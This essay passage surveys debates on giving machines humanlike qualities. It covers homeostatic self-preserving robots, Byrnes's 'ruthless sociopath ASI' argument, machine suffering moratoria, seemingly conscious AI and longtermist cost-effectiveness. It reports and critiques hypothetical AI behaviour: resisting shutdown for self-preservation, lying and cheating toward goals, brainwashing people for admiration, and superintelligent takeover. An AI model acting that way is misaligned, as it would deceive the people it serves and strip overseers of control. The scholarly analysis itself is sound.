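Living things survive by keeping quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits, a process called homeostasis. According to Wyrick's summary, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that a machine that had to do the same for its own "virtual body" would be vulnerable and would try to preserve itself, much as an animal does. It might then adapt, behave intelligently and perhaps respond with empathy. Zhu's institute in Beijing, discussed in the previous section, also wants agents to act on values of their own, but Man and Damasio would base those values on staying intact.

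A delivery robot, for example, might have to keep its battery above 20% and its motor below 80°C. Its programmers define its discomfort as the total distance outside these limits, counting each percentage point or degree as one unit. At 15% charge and 83°C, its discomfort is 5 + 3 = 8. If climbing a steep hill would raise that to 20 and resting in the shade would lower it to 2, the robot rests. It has something at stake in what it does, and its programmers didn't have to write a separate rule about hills.

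Man and Damasio proposed this kind of machine but did not test one. Even a successful robot would leave open the most important claim, that regulating itself produces feeling. A thermostat also keeps a quantity within limits, and hardly anyone thinks it feels cold. Supporters can reply that a thermostat regulates a room, while the robot regulates the conditions of its own survival. This is a real difference in design, but no test of the robot's behaviour could show that the difference produces feeling.

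Adding self-preservation to a capable machine is also risky, because it gives the machine another reason to resist being switched off. *Artificial Emotion* reports that supporters of machine homeostasis are more hopeful, arguing that machines that sense both their own internal states and people's emotions may not inevitably threaten humanity. But a machine can sense someone's fear and exploit it, as the fraud chatbot would. Laukkonen and colleagues have a better answer, which is to include other beings' welfare in the machine's own balance. A pedestrian's injury would then add to the delivery robot's discomfort, at a weight that someone would have to choose.

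These researchers also disagree about whether a well-behaved machine needs to feel anything. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an AI may need conscious experience to be truly aligned with human values. If they are right, developers could not build a truly safe machine without giving it experiences, possibly including suffering. Byrnes leans towards finding and labelling a machine's concepts of human emotions, which might give it social motives without the emotions themselves, though he is unsure whether his preferred way of making a machine honest would work without them.

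## Whether machines should be given humanlike qualities

People who agree on how to build humanlike qualities into a machine may still disagree about whether to do it. Byrnes wants to copy some human social drives, while Dietrich and colleagues think it is immoral to build a humanlike psychology at all. The answer may depend on which quality is being considered, since the main arguments for humanlike machines concern conscience and moral judgement, while those against concern feeling and the appearance of feeling.

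### Conscience as a safety measure

A person who understood others perfectly but felt no guilt or sympathy could do a lot of damage, and a very capable machine with the same character could do more. Byrnes sets out this worry in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine that could run a company for years or invent a new science would need some method of finding actions that work, because random actions almost never would.
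2. Only two methods work in practice. The machine can search for whatever actions bring about an outcome it wants, or it can copy what skilled humans do.
3. Search leads to ruthless behaviour unless programmers prevent it, and nobody knows how to prevent it reliably.
4. Copying can't take a machine far beyond what humans already know, so a superintelligence will have to rely on search.

Byrnes concludes that a superintelligence will lie, cheat and let people die whenever this serves its goals, unless engineers find a way to give it something like a conscience.

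The third step explains Byrnes's worry that a machine rewarded only for people's pleasure might keep them drugged. A thorough enough search would find that option. Byrnes says that anyone who built this kind of system before language models became dominant will have seen small versions of the problem. He doesn't mind ruthless search in a program that plays chess or designs chips. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain such search, and he wants programmers to work out an equivalent.

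The fourth step is less secure. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless by default, because engineers first train them to imitate human writing and most humans are not ruthless. A commenter on the essay pointed out that companies now add more and more training that rewards success, and asked whether a machine could learn how people invent things by imitating them, while keeping human social instincts. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate someone who knows a subject, but not the process of learning a completely new one.

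Byrnes last revised the essay in February 2026. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so they are clearly not limited to what humans already knew. Either imitation can achieve more than he expected, which would be reassuring, or the newer training has added more of the search he worries about. Researchers could look for evidence by checking whether the models that make the most discoveries also cheat the most.

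Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, also compares machines to psychopaths, who are especially dangerous because they can imitate empathy. A machine that acted lovingly because this served its goals could stop as soon as its calculations changed. Stewart doesn't think engineers can solve this problem, because he believes ethical understanding requires emotions that only a biological nervous system can produce, and that nobody can manufacture or simulate such a system. If he is right, machines can't be given a conscience, and the psychopath comparison is a reason not to give them much power. But his vivid description of how fear and love feel in a human body does not show that caring about someone requires such a body.

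Another objection is that human motives include rivalry and self-preservation as well as kindness. Fasulo (2020), in *On the Construction of Artificial Moral Agents Agents*, argues that a real moral agent must be free to choose between right and wrong. A free and highly intelligent machine would probably want to preserve and improve itself, which would require resources that people also need. It might come to regard humans as humans regard ants. Fasulo would therefore put off building one.

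Byrnes takes a version of this objection seriously. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a machine that wants admiration and gets it by brainwashing people into adoring fans. He also considers whether a kind agent would stay kind if it had extreme power, since people with unchecked power over others often behave badly. He finds some hope in the fact that people can take pride in how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, whose approval they can't get by brainwashing. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he says held great power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Byrnes acknowledges that Lee's power was never absolute.

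Engineers may not have to give machines every human motive. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects eight writers' separate views on moral machines. One of them, Alejandro Rosas, argues that natural selection made humans both selfish and moral, whereas a machine could have the moral norms without the temptation to break them. This is a good answer to Fasulo, because a machine doesn't need the freedom to do wrong to be safe. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes's worry about admiration, because in his plan the same drive that makes a machine respect norms could also make it crave approval, so engineers can't simply remove the craving.

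### Do machines need to be moral agents?

Another argument for moral machines is that even ordinary robots will have to make moral judgements. Robots increasingly work in places such as hospitals and roads, where a bad decision can hurt someone. Their designers can't foresee every situation, and a human can't always step in.

Whether this follows depends on what counts as a moral machine. Both sides use a scale by the philosopher James Moor:

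| Moor's term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | It affects people for good or ill | A kettle that can burn someone |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built good behaviour in | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents moral principles and applies them to new situations | A care robot that weighs a patient's safety against the patient's wishes |
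| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human |

Nobody objects to the cash machine. The dispute is mostly about explicit ethical agents.

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) argues that a machine can be in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. An AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, but people train it to be safe and don't expect it to reason about ethics. Engineers have long dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as the sensor on a lift door, or by restricting where people use them. The program AlphaGo makes moves its designers can't predict, but this is harmless because it only plays Go.

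They also think that calling a robot "moral" invites people to believe it cares about them, and that handing moral decisions to machines could weaken people's own judgement. They recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the issues.

One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples works against their argument. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. They use this case to show how hard it would be to program a machine to do the right thing. But a car that will not start for any drunk driver follows a simple safety rule, which is the kind of design they recommend. A car that could detect that she was in danger might have let her escape.

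Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe three kinds of situation where safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull them out either.
- Two people's safety conflicts. A robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
- Safety conflicts with another value. A patient may refuse to take a medicine that would help.

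They want machines to have moral judgement only where these situations arise and leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate, so a toaster would not need it.

Their favourite example is a self-driving car that can't avoid hitting someone and has to choose whom to hit. This is a poor case for moral reasoning in machines, because designers can write the rule into the car in advance. Rosas, who supports building artificial moral agents, thinks such cars should just follow the law. The patient who refuses medicine is a better case, because the robot has to work out whether the patient understands the risk, is confused or dislikes the taste, and no designer could list all the possibilities. The robot could call a nurse, but Adam Poulsen, another of the eight contributors, expects moral machines to become necessary in healthcare because there are too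 few carers.

Poulsen proposes a compromise, which he illustrates with a self-driving wheelchair. The wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the controls and go faster, because independence matters to people who need care. If the user is about to hit something, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again. It can adjust to some extent to what its user values, but safety always takes priority.

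Not all defenders of this research want the machines put into use. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built simple ethical robots, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. In 2019 he thought a moratorium on selling them was premature, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Companies now sell language models trained on written principles, so a moratorium today could affect products that many people use. These models are also hard to restrict to harmless settings. A chatbot may be asked about a recipe and then about whether to report a colleague. Erica Neely, also one of the eight, similarly argued that general AI would end up in too many kinds of situation for a human to supervise each one.

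Even a machine that gives excellent moral advice may not be responsible for it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not moral agents because they sample text from a set of probabilities rather than choosing it, and do not commit themselves to what they produce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and need not have a stable one of its own.

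A critic could reply that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz answers first that engineers may never build a machine that behaves like a moral agent in every respect. This doubt is reasonable for today's machines, but it would not apply to a machine that did behave that way.

These objections bear more on whether machines can be blamed than on whether they are useful. A chess program can find good moves without being committed to anything. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who develop ethical machines, are glad that their machines lack the qualities that make humans responsible, because the blame then stays with the people who designed and built them. They also think ethical robots should recognise human emotions but have none of their own, since emotions often lead people to behave badly.

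### Machines as successors

Some writers hope that machines will replace humanity because they expect the machines to be morally better. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote a 2001 article by Eric Dietrich, who argued that humans are genetically wired for immorality and should "exit the stage" in favour of machines. Dietrich later co-wrote the case against humanlike psychology described above. The two positions are compatible if the machines that replace humans are very unlike them.

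Stewart understands the appeal of giving up responsibility for a world full of injustice, but calls it a dangerous temptation. He thinks only beings that feel the consequences of their actions can be trusted to lead. A simpler objection is that being morally better wouldn't entitle machines to replace people, whatever they can feel, just as being kinder doesn't entitle someone to their neighbour's house. Dietrich would need to persuade people to make way for the machines, and people who disagree about morality would also disagree about whether the machines were an improvement.

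### Suffering on a large scale

If machines could feel, building them could be a terrible mistake even if they treated people well. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. According to *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), he starts from pathocentrism, the view that all beings that can feel, and only those beings, matter morally for their own sake, whether they are made of cells or silicon.

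Engineers might unintentionally create a program that suffers, and software is easy to copy. If a company ran a million copies of such a program, one design error would cause a million cases of suffering. Metzinger calls this danger an explosion of negative phenomenology, meaning a huge increase in bad experiences.

The number of artificial beings could grow far beyond a million. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, cite a rough estimate that 10<sup>38</sup> humans could live per century if people settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Artificial beings could be even more numerous, because they could be simpler than humans and use less energy. Many might exist only inside a computer, with no face or voice to alert anyone to their distress. Even a small probability of suffering on this scale would be serious.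 Harris and Anthis reviewed 294 works on the moral standing of artificial beings and found widespread agreement that some could deserve moral consideration in the future. But people who think the idea absurd are less likely to write about it, so this agreement probably overstates support among scholars generally.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, a 2024 reply to Metzinger, objects that his argument makes a category error by treating machines as the kind of thing that can suffer. If they aren't, a moratorium protects nobody. But a moderate chance that machines can suffer would be enough to justify caution, so Metzinger's critics would have to show that the chance is very small.

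Formosa and Ryan instead reply that human babies can suffer too, and that this is a reason to look after them, not to avoid having children. The comparison is weak because parents can tell when a baby is in distress, whereas people might not recognize suffering in a machine and could create a million suffering machines by accident.

It would be better still to give machines the benefits of pain without the suffering. Pain helps keep animals from injuring themselves, and a warning signal that doesn't feel like anything might protect a robot in the same way. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* raises doubts about this possibility. If those doubts are justified, the self-preserving machines that Man and Damasio proposed would be especially worrying, because protecting themselves could require them to suffer.

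The moratorium's scope depends on what "knowingly risks" means. Someone who thinks large language models have a 1% chance of becoming conscious could take it to cover most work on general AI, while someone who thinks the chance is zero could apply it only to a few laboratories that openly try to build conscious machines. Metzinger wants to refine the moratorium over time and tie it to more precise, evidence-based limits, but researchers have to produce that evidence.

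In their 2025 paper "Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research", Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas argue for research under rules. They want organisations to study machine consciousness mainly to prevent mistreatment and suffering, and to create conscious systems only if doing so serves that purpose and safeguards are in place. Organisations should also proceed in stages, take care over what they publish and avoid overconfident claims. Research under these rules could produce the tests that Metzinger's plan needs. But the rules are voluntary, and a company that stands to profit from a machine with feelings would have a motive to interpret them loosely.

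Metzinger's moratorium would still allow people to examine existing systems for signs of suffering, since this does not create a new conscious being. The two proposals conflict mainly over whether to build something that might suffer so that researchers can learn from it.

### Machines that only seem human

A machine can cause trouble by appearing to have feelings, even if it has none. In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned that developers could soon build "seemingly conscious AI" by combining fluent language, a long memory, an appealing personality and claims to have experiences. He thought many people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights or even citizenship. He concluded that companies should build AI to serve people rather than to be a person.

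People are easily convinced that a machine is humanlike. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) recounts how ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, dazzled users by imitating a therapist with a few simple rules. Modern chatbots are much better at imitating people, and a company that charges for companionship has a reason to encourage this belief.

Some critics want a legal ban on lifelike AI. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* argues that robots should look and sound like robots, because there is no benefit in letting AI appear human. It predicts that companies will exploit the confusion by demanding "AI rights" to increase their own power. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) asks only for a change in how machines sound. A robotic voice would help people who answer the phone tell whether the caller is a person. It would do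 less to prevent attachment to machines, since ELIZA impressed people using only text.

Attachment may matter most for people who depend on others for care. Formosa and Ryan discuss the concern that children, who readily assume that robots have emotions, could form unhealthy attachments to them and find it harder to bond with people. Robot carers for isolated elderly people could also become an excuse for neglecting them. Formosa and Ryan treat these as reasons for caution in particular settings, not for a general ban. Comparing people who use AI companions with people who don't would not show the companions' effects, because lonely people may be more likely to look for one. Researchers could instead assign some adult volunteers to use a companion and others not to, then compare the two groups' loneliness months later.

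The claim that lifelike AI has no benefit looks too strong. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans cite studies in which mental health chatbots showed promise in reducing depression, anxiety and loneliness. They also cite risks, including dependence and "delusional spirals", in which a companion keeps reinforcing a user's false beliefs. A chatbot might help without seeming human. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same advice, one from a chatbot that claims to care and the other from a chatbot that says plainly it is a program.

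Formosa and Ryan deny that pretended emotion is always deceptive. An actor who weeps on stage deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is a performance. The two make an exception for young children, who may not know the difference. The Andersons are stricter and think it is wrong to try to fool any vulnerable person, including elderly people, into believing a robot has feelings for them. The comparison with actors is also weaker for products people use every day. A play ends after a few hours, but an AI companion can send messages all night, and someone who knew at first that it was pretending may gradually stop thinking about that.

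Suleyman's policy could also make the machine suffering that worries Metzinger harder to detect. If companies train every machine to deny having feelings, a machine that did suffer could not tell anyone. Losing such reports may matter little, since developers can also train a machine to claim feelings it doesn't have, but it is a reason to look for evidence inside the machines as well as in what they say.

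### What the public thinks

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient (able to have good and bad experiences) and needed legal protection. Google fired him. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey from a few months earlier of a nationally representative sample of 1,232 American adults. The researchers repeated the survey with 1,169 new respondents in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and asked another 1,099 people further questions that year.

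| View in 2023 | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Some AI is already sentient | About 20% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 38% |
| Support banning AI smarter than humans | 63% |
| Support banning sentient AI | 69% |

The median respondent expected sentient AI within five years. Support for legal rights had barely changed from 37% in 2021, but opposition to building sentient AI had grown.

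Someone can consistently support both a ban and legal rights if they think nobody should create a sentient machine but the law should protect any that is created. Some people may want a ban because they fear the machines, and others because they pity them. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since people tend to agree too readily when asked whether they agree or disagree with a statement. The figures also date from 2023, when far fewer people had spent time talking to a chatbot.

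Support for machine rights also depends on which rights are proposed. Anthis and colleagues describe an earlier study that presented about 1,400 people with 11 possible rights for AI. Participants tended to reject most of them, including free speech and the right to enter contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment. Public opinion can't settle whether machines can suffer, but it suggests that a moratorium on sentient AI could be popular in the United States, though support might fall if the moratorium delayed a product people wanted.

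### Which qualities each argument reaches

No argument covers all five qualities of artificial humanity:

| Argument | Qualities it supports | Qualities it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience makes machines safer | Moral judgement and social motives, with enough empathy to recognise what people feel | Parts of selfhood and social motives, such as self-preservation and the desire for status |
| Machines among people must be moral agents | Moral judgement in some jobs, and recognising emotions | None |
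| Machines could suffer in vast numbers | None | Feeling, including the kind of empathy that shares another's pain |
| Machines that seem human mislead people | None | The imitation of empathy, selfhood and feeling, whether or not the machine has them |

A machine could in principle satisfy all four arguments if it judged well, cared how people were doing and noticed when they were upset, but felt nothing and did not pretend otherwise. But nobody knows whether a machine can care about people without feeling anything. If it can't, someone who accepts both Byrnes's argument and Metzinger's would have to choose between a superintelligence that may be ruthless and one that may suffer, or oppose building either.

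## The case for putting the long term first

In 1982 I. J. Good, the mathematician who had warned of an intelligence explosion, said that little had been written about ethical machines because "the urgent drives out the important," a remark Tomasik quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. The imbalance Good described is real. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program can complain and may find a lawyer, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

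People who want to put long-term AI safety first usually rely on four premises:

1. The stakes are very large, because advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently worse off.
2. Work done now can make this less likely.
3. Few people are doing the work, so each extra person or dollar makes more difference.
4. The work takes years to mature, so it can't wait until the danger is obvious.

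Even if all four claims are true, they show only that the work is worth doing. Anyone who wants to put it ahead of near-term ethics also has to compare the two.

### What an extra dollar can do

Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most, often make such comparisons by splitting the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

value of an extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

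- Importance is how much good it would do to solve 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve by increasing resources by 1%.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per dollar. An extra $1 million adds 1% to a field that already has $100 million, but only 0.01% to a field that has $10 billion. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field. But a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. If Andrew Ng is right that worrying about advanced AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, the problem's tractability is close to zero, and an extra dollar spent on it does almost no good.

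It can be simpler to estimate the effect on risk directly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that $10 million lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the change in probability by the number of lives gives the expected lives saved:

| Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 100 trillion future people |
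|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 800 | 10 million |
| One in 10 billion | 0.8 | 10,000 |

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at about $4,000, so $10 million would save about 2,500 people. Bednets do better in both rows if only people alive now count, while safety research does better in both if 100 trillion future people count as well. In this example, the change in probability matters a great deal, but less than the decision about whom to count.

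Hiring audits rarely save lives, so a donor who wants to do the most measurable good in the next few years might choose bednets over both near-term AI ethics and long-term AI work.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill think future people should count. They defend a strong version of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. In their version, these effects are the most important feature of what people do today.

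They apply it to a few especially important decisions, such as how a society or donor should spend money that could go to any cause, or which career someone should choose. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. By "far future" they mean roughly everything after the next 100 years. They don't deny that bednets do a great deal of good.

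The future could contain a very large number of lives. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with 10 billion lives per century, there will be 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) future lives. This is their most cautious estimate. Their main estimate, 10<sup>24</sup>, allows for people settling other planets or for conscious digital beings.

Most effects of an action fade, so a large future isn't enough to justify putting the long term first. Greaves and MacAskill look for cases in which the world could soon settle into one of several states that would last an extremely long time. Extinction is one, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Another is rule by an artificial superintelligence with bad goals, or by a dictator who uses a superintelligence to crush every rebellion and eventually hands over power to it. Because many people might still live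 under such a ruler, preventing this outcome would be valuable even to someone who sees nothing bad in happy people never being born.

Their estimate for AI safety has three steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% over the coming century.
2. Carefully spending $1 billion would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.
3. The money therefore reduces the risk by one in 100,000, which on the cautious estimate of the future saves a billion expected lives, or 100 for every $100.

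Spending $100 on bednets saves an average of 0.025 lives. Spending it on AI safety is estimated to save 100 lives, or 4,000 times as many, even on a small estimate of how many people will live in the future. On the main estimate, it saves a trillion.

The 0.1% risk is low compared with the median estimate of 5% that AI researchers gave in a survey published in 2018. The assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes has much less support, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. Their result depends heavily on this assumption. With the same cautious estimate of the future, $100 spent on pandemic preparedness saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than if it were spent on bednets. The case for AI safety is far stronger only because they think a dollar spent there reduces risk about 5,000 times as much.

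The argument also requires that a life not count for less just because it is in the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count about 1/21,000 as much as a life today, and the far future would hardly matter. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but economists are more divided.

### Would surviving this century be enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of this moral framework and disputes the arithmetic. His *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Anyone who survives this century gets its value plus the same prospects again, so the expected value of the future, W, is

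W = (1 − r) × (v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving this century is therefore worth v + W, or v/r. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, they raise their chance of surviving it by f × r. The gain is f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Removing this century's risk completely (f = 1) is worth one extra century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. At 20% per century, humanity is likely to die out fairly soon anyway, so saving it once doesn't secure a long future.

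This model greatly lowers Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the value of AI safety. With a 20% risk of extinction per century and 10 billion lives per century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. Reducing the risk by one in 100,000 is worth 500,000 lives, at a cost of $2,000 per life. AI safety still saves more lives per dollar than bednets, but only twice as many instead of 4,000 times as many, and a small error in the estimates could make bednets the better choice.

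A long future is more likely if the present is a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall. The table gives Thorstad's figures, in centuries of human life, for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. They assume a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | If later risk is 1% per century | If later risk is 0.01% per century |
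|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The case for putting the long term first requires the danger to end soon and almost completely. Thorstad doubts that it will. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give few details about how this would reduce the risk so much. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that danger in the model comes from consumption, when the main worries are about new technology, and that the model's results depend on societies dividing their resources optimally.

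He leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period by managing every later risk. The omission is understandable in one paper, but it is crucial here. If a safe superintelligence could protect humanity for millions of years, getting its design right would be worth far more than one century. It would also need enormous power, which is why a superintelligence under a dictator is so frightening. Longtermists can add that they don't need to be sure, because even a 1% chance of the best case in the table is alone worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times the value in the worst case.

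In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also questions the number of future people. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and if they settle at about 1.66 children per woman, one projection puts all future births at no more than 20 to 30 billion. If 30 billion future lives are at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save about 300,000 lives, compared with 250,000 if it were spent on bednets. Nobody can predict birth rates thousands of years ahead, and Thorstad mostly sets aside digital minds, which could become far more numerous than humans. Still, his calculation is a good reason not to treat 100 trillion future lives as a minimum.

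### Cluelessness about distant effects

Longtermists in the Middle Ages would probably not have thought of bringing the scientific revolution forward. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that they might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. People today may be making similar mistakes without knowing it.

People can sometimes ignore long-term effects they can't predict. A trip to the shops may delay someone else by a minute, change which children are born and so alter all of later history. But staying at home could do the same, and nobody has reason to expect either to turn out better, so these effects cancel out when people compare the two. Safety research is different because it has an intended effect. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that such research is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer.

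Research on long-term AI risk could do both good and harm. A method that makes AI obey its owner would help prevent an AI takeover, but would also be useful to a dictator. If the research has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help. A 4,000-fold advantage over bednets would shrink to 800-fold. The problem is more serious if nobody can justify a single figure. If reasonable estimates of the chance that it helps range from 45% to 60%, the research is harmful in expectation at one end and hugely valuable at the other, so a donor can't use the calculation to decide whether to fund it.

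Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range of estimates is this unfavourable to AI safety, although they are less confident about this than about the best single estimate. They give an example of estimates that would make bednets the better use of money. If there were only 100 trillion future lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed 0.001% of that chance, safety spending would save 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable. The catastrophe estimate does look too low, since today's AI agents already do some of the research that could lead to superintelligence. The low estimate of what the money would achieve is much harder to rule out.

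Thorstad draws a more limited conclusion in *The scope of longtermism*. According to Harris's *Summary*, he thinks long-term effects determine the best choice less often than longtermists suppose, because many effects fade or are unpredictable, and people may not know about the options that would most benefit the future. But in a talk on the paper, he grants that a philanthropist who can support any cause "could do far worse" than a longtermist one. His argument is therefore more relevant to a city choosing benefits software than to a large foundation choosing among causes.

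### Tiny probabilities

Suppose someone can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, 1,000 times as many as the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

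Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose a long series of gambles begins with a certain benefit, and each gamble is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but offers a much larger prize. Each step seems worth taking, yet together they lead to the fanatical gamble, a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who rejects that gamble must reject some step along the way, which means refusing a minute reduction in probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

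The objection also depends on who is acting. Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. That is larger than a cyclist's risk of dying on a 35-mile ride, which is about one in a million, and wearing a helmet on such a ride isn't considered fanatical. A donor who gives $10,000 of the $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 10 billion, which is much harder to compare with ordinary precautions. Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities could therefore refuse to donate and still want the government to pay for safety research. But a single vote also has a tiny chance of deciding an election, and many people still think they should vote.

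### Duties to people harmed now

An outcome can be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill connect the two by arguing that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule forbids it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant.

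Some critics object to adding up small benefits across many people. A family left homeless by an error in a benefits program has a strong claim to help, while safety research improves each future person's prospects only minutely. On some moral views, no number of these tiny claims can outweigh the family's. Karri Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill have not shown such views to be clearly mistaken. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these views would also imply that a British man had no duty to fight in the Second World War, because his fighting would have made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects. Yet it is plausible that he had such a duty.

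Whoever causes a harm has a special duty to repair it. A government that wrongly stops a family's payments owes the family that money, even if the same sum would do more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill's argument covers only decisions without serious moral constraints, so it does not justify governments' neglect of people their own systems have harmed. It applies best to a donor who has harmed nobody and is choosing between causes.

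Rejecting longtermism completely is harder. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson, 2023) presents a series of impossibility results against critics who would reject it on moral grounds even if people had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people.

### Is the field still neglected?

Greaves and MacAskill called neglectedness "crucial" to their argument for strong longtermism. When they wrote, only one major foundation had AI safety and policy as a key focus, it budgeted under $30 million a year for that work, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

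In 2014 Tomasik doubted that early work on AI was astronomically more valuable than other projects, partly because he expected society to "pick up the slack" as the topic became more prominent. By February 2015 he was reporting that the publicity had come far sooner than he had imagined. Anthropic's transfer of staff to work that included alignment is a more recent sign of this growing attention.

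The field has very probably more than doubled since 2021. If tractability stays the same, a field ten times as large makes each extra dollar a tenth as valuable. Greaves and MacAskill's figures make that dollar 4,000 times as valuable as one spent on bednets, which would fall to 400 times, so growth hardly affects the argument. But if it was only twice as valuable, as in Thorstad's simple model, the same growth would make a dollar spent on bednets five times as valuable.

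Growth may also be uneven, because AI companies have a commercial reason to make their products reliable but less reason to pay for research that might show a product should not be released. An outside donor could probably do more good by funding that research. Near-term ethics has neglected areas too, such as enforcement of New York's hiring law, and a fair comparison has to apply the same formula to them.

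Research takes years, so whether it should start now depends on when advanced AI arrives. If general AI arrives in 2028, a student who starts a doctorate in AI safety now will probably finish too late, and money should go to people who can help immediately. If it is many decades away, donors could save their money until they know more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that societies could set up a fund for this purpose. They cite Benjamin Franklin, who invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990, Boston's investment had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. The case for training researchers now is strongest if general AI is far enough away for them to finish but close enough that delaying their training would leave too little time.

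### Safety before speed

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with the best argument for building general AI as fast as possible. If an advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster of galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives, even without digital minds. Bostrom calls this loss "astronomical waste", though the forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the loss from failure.

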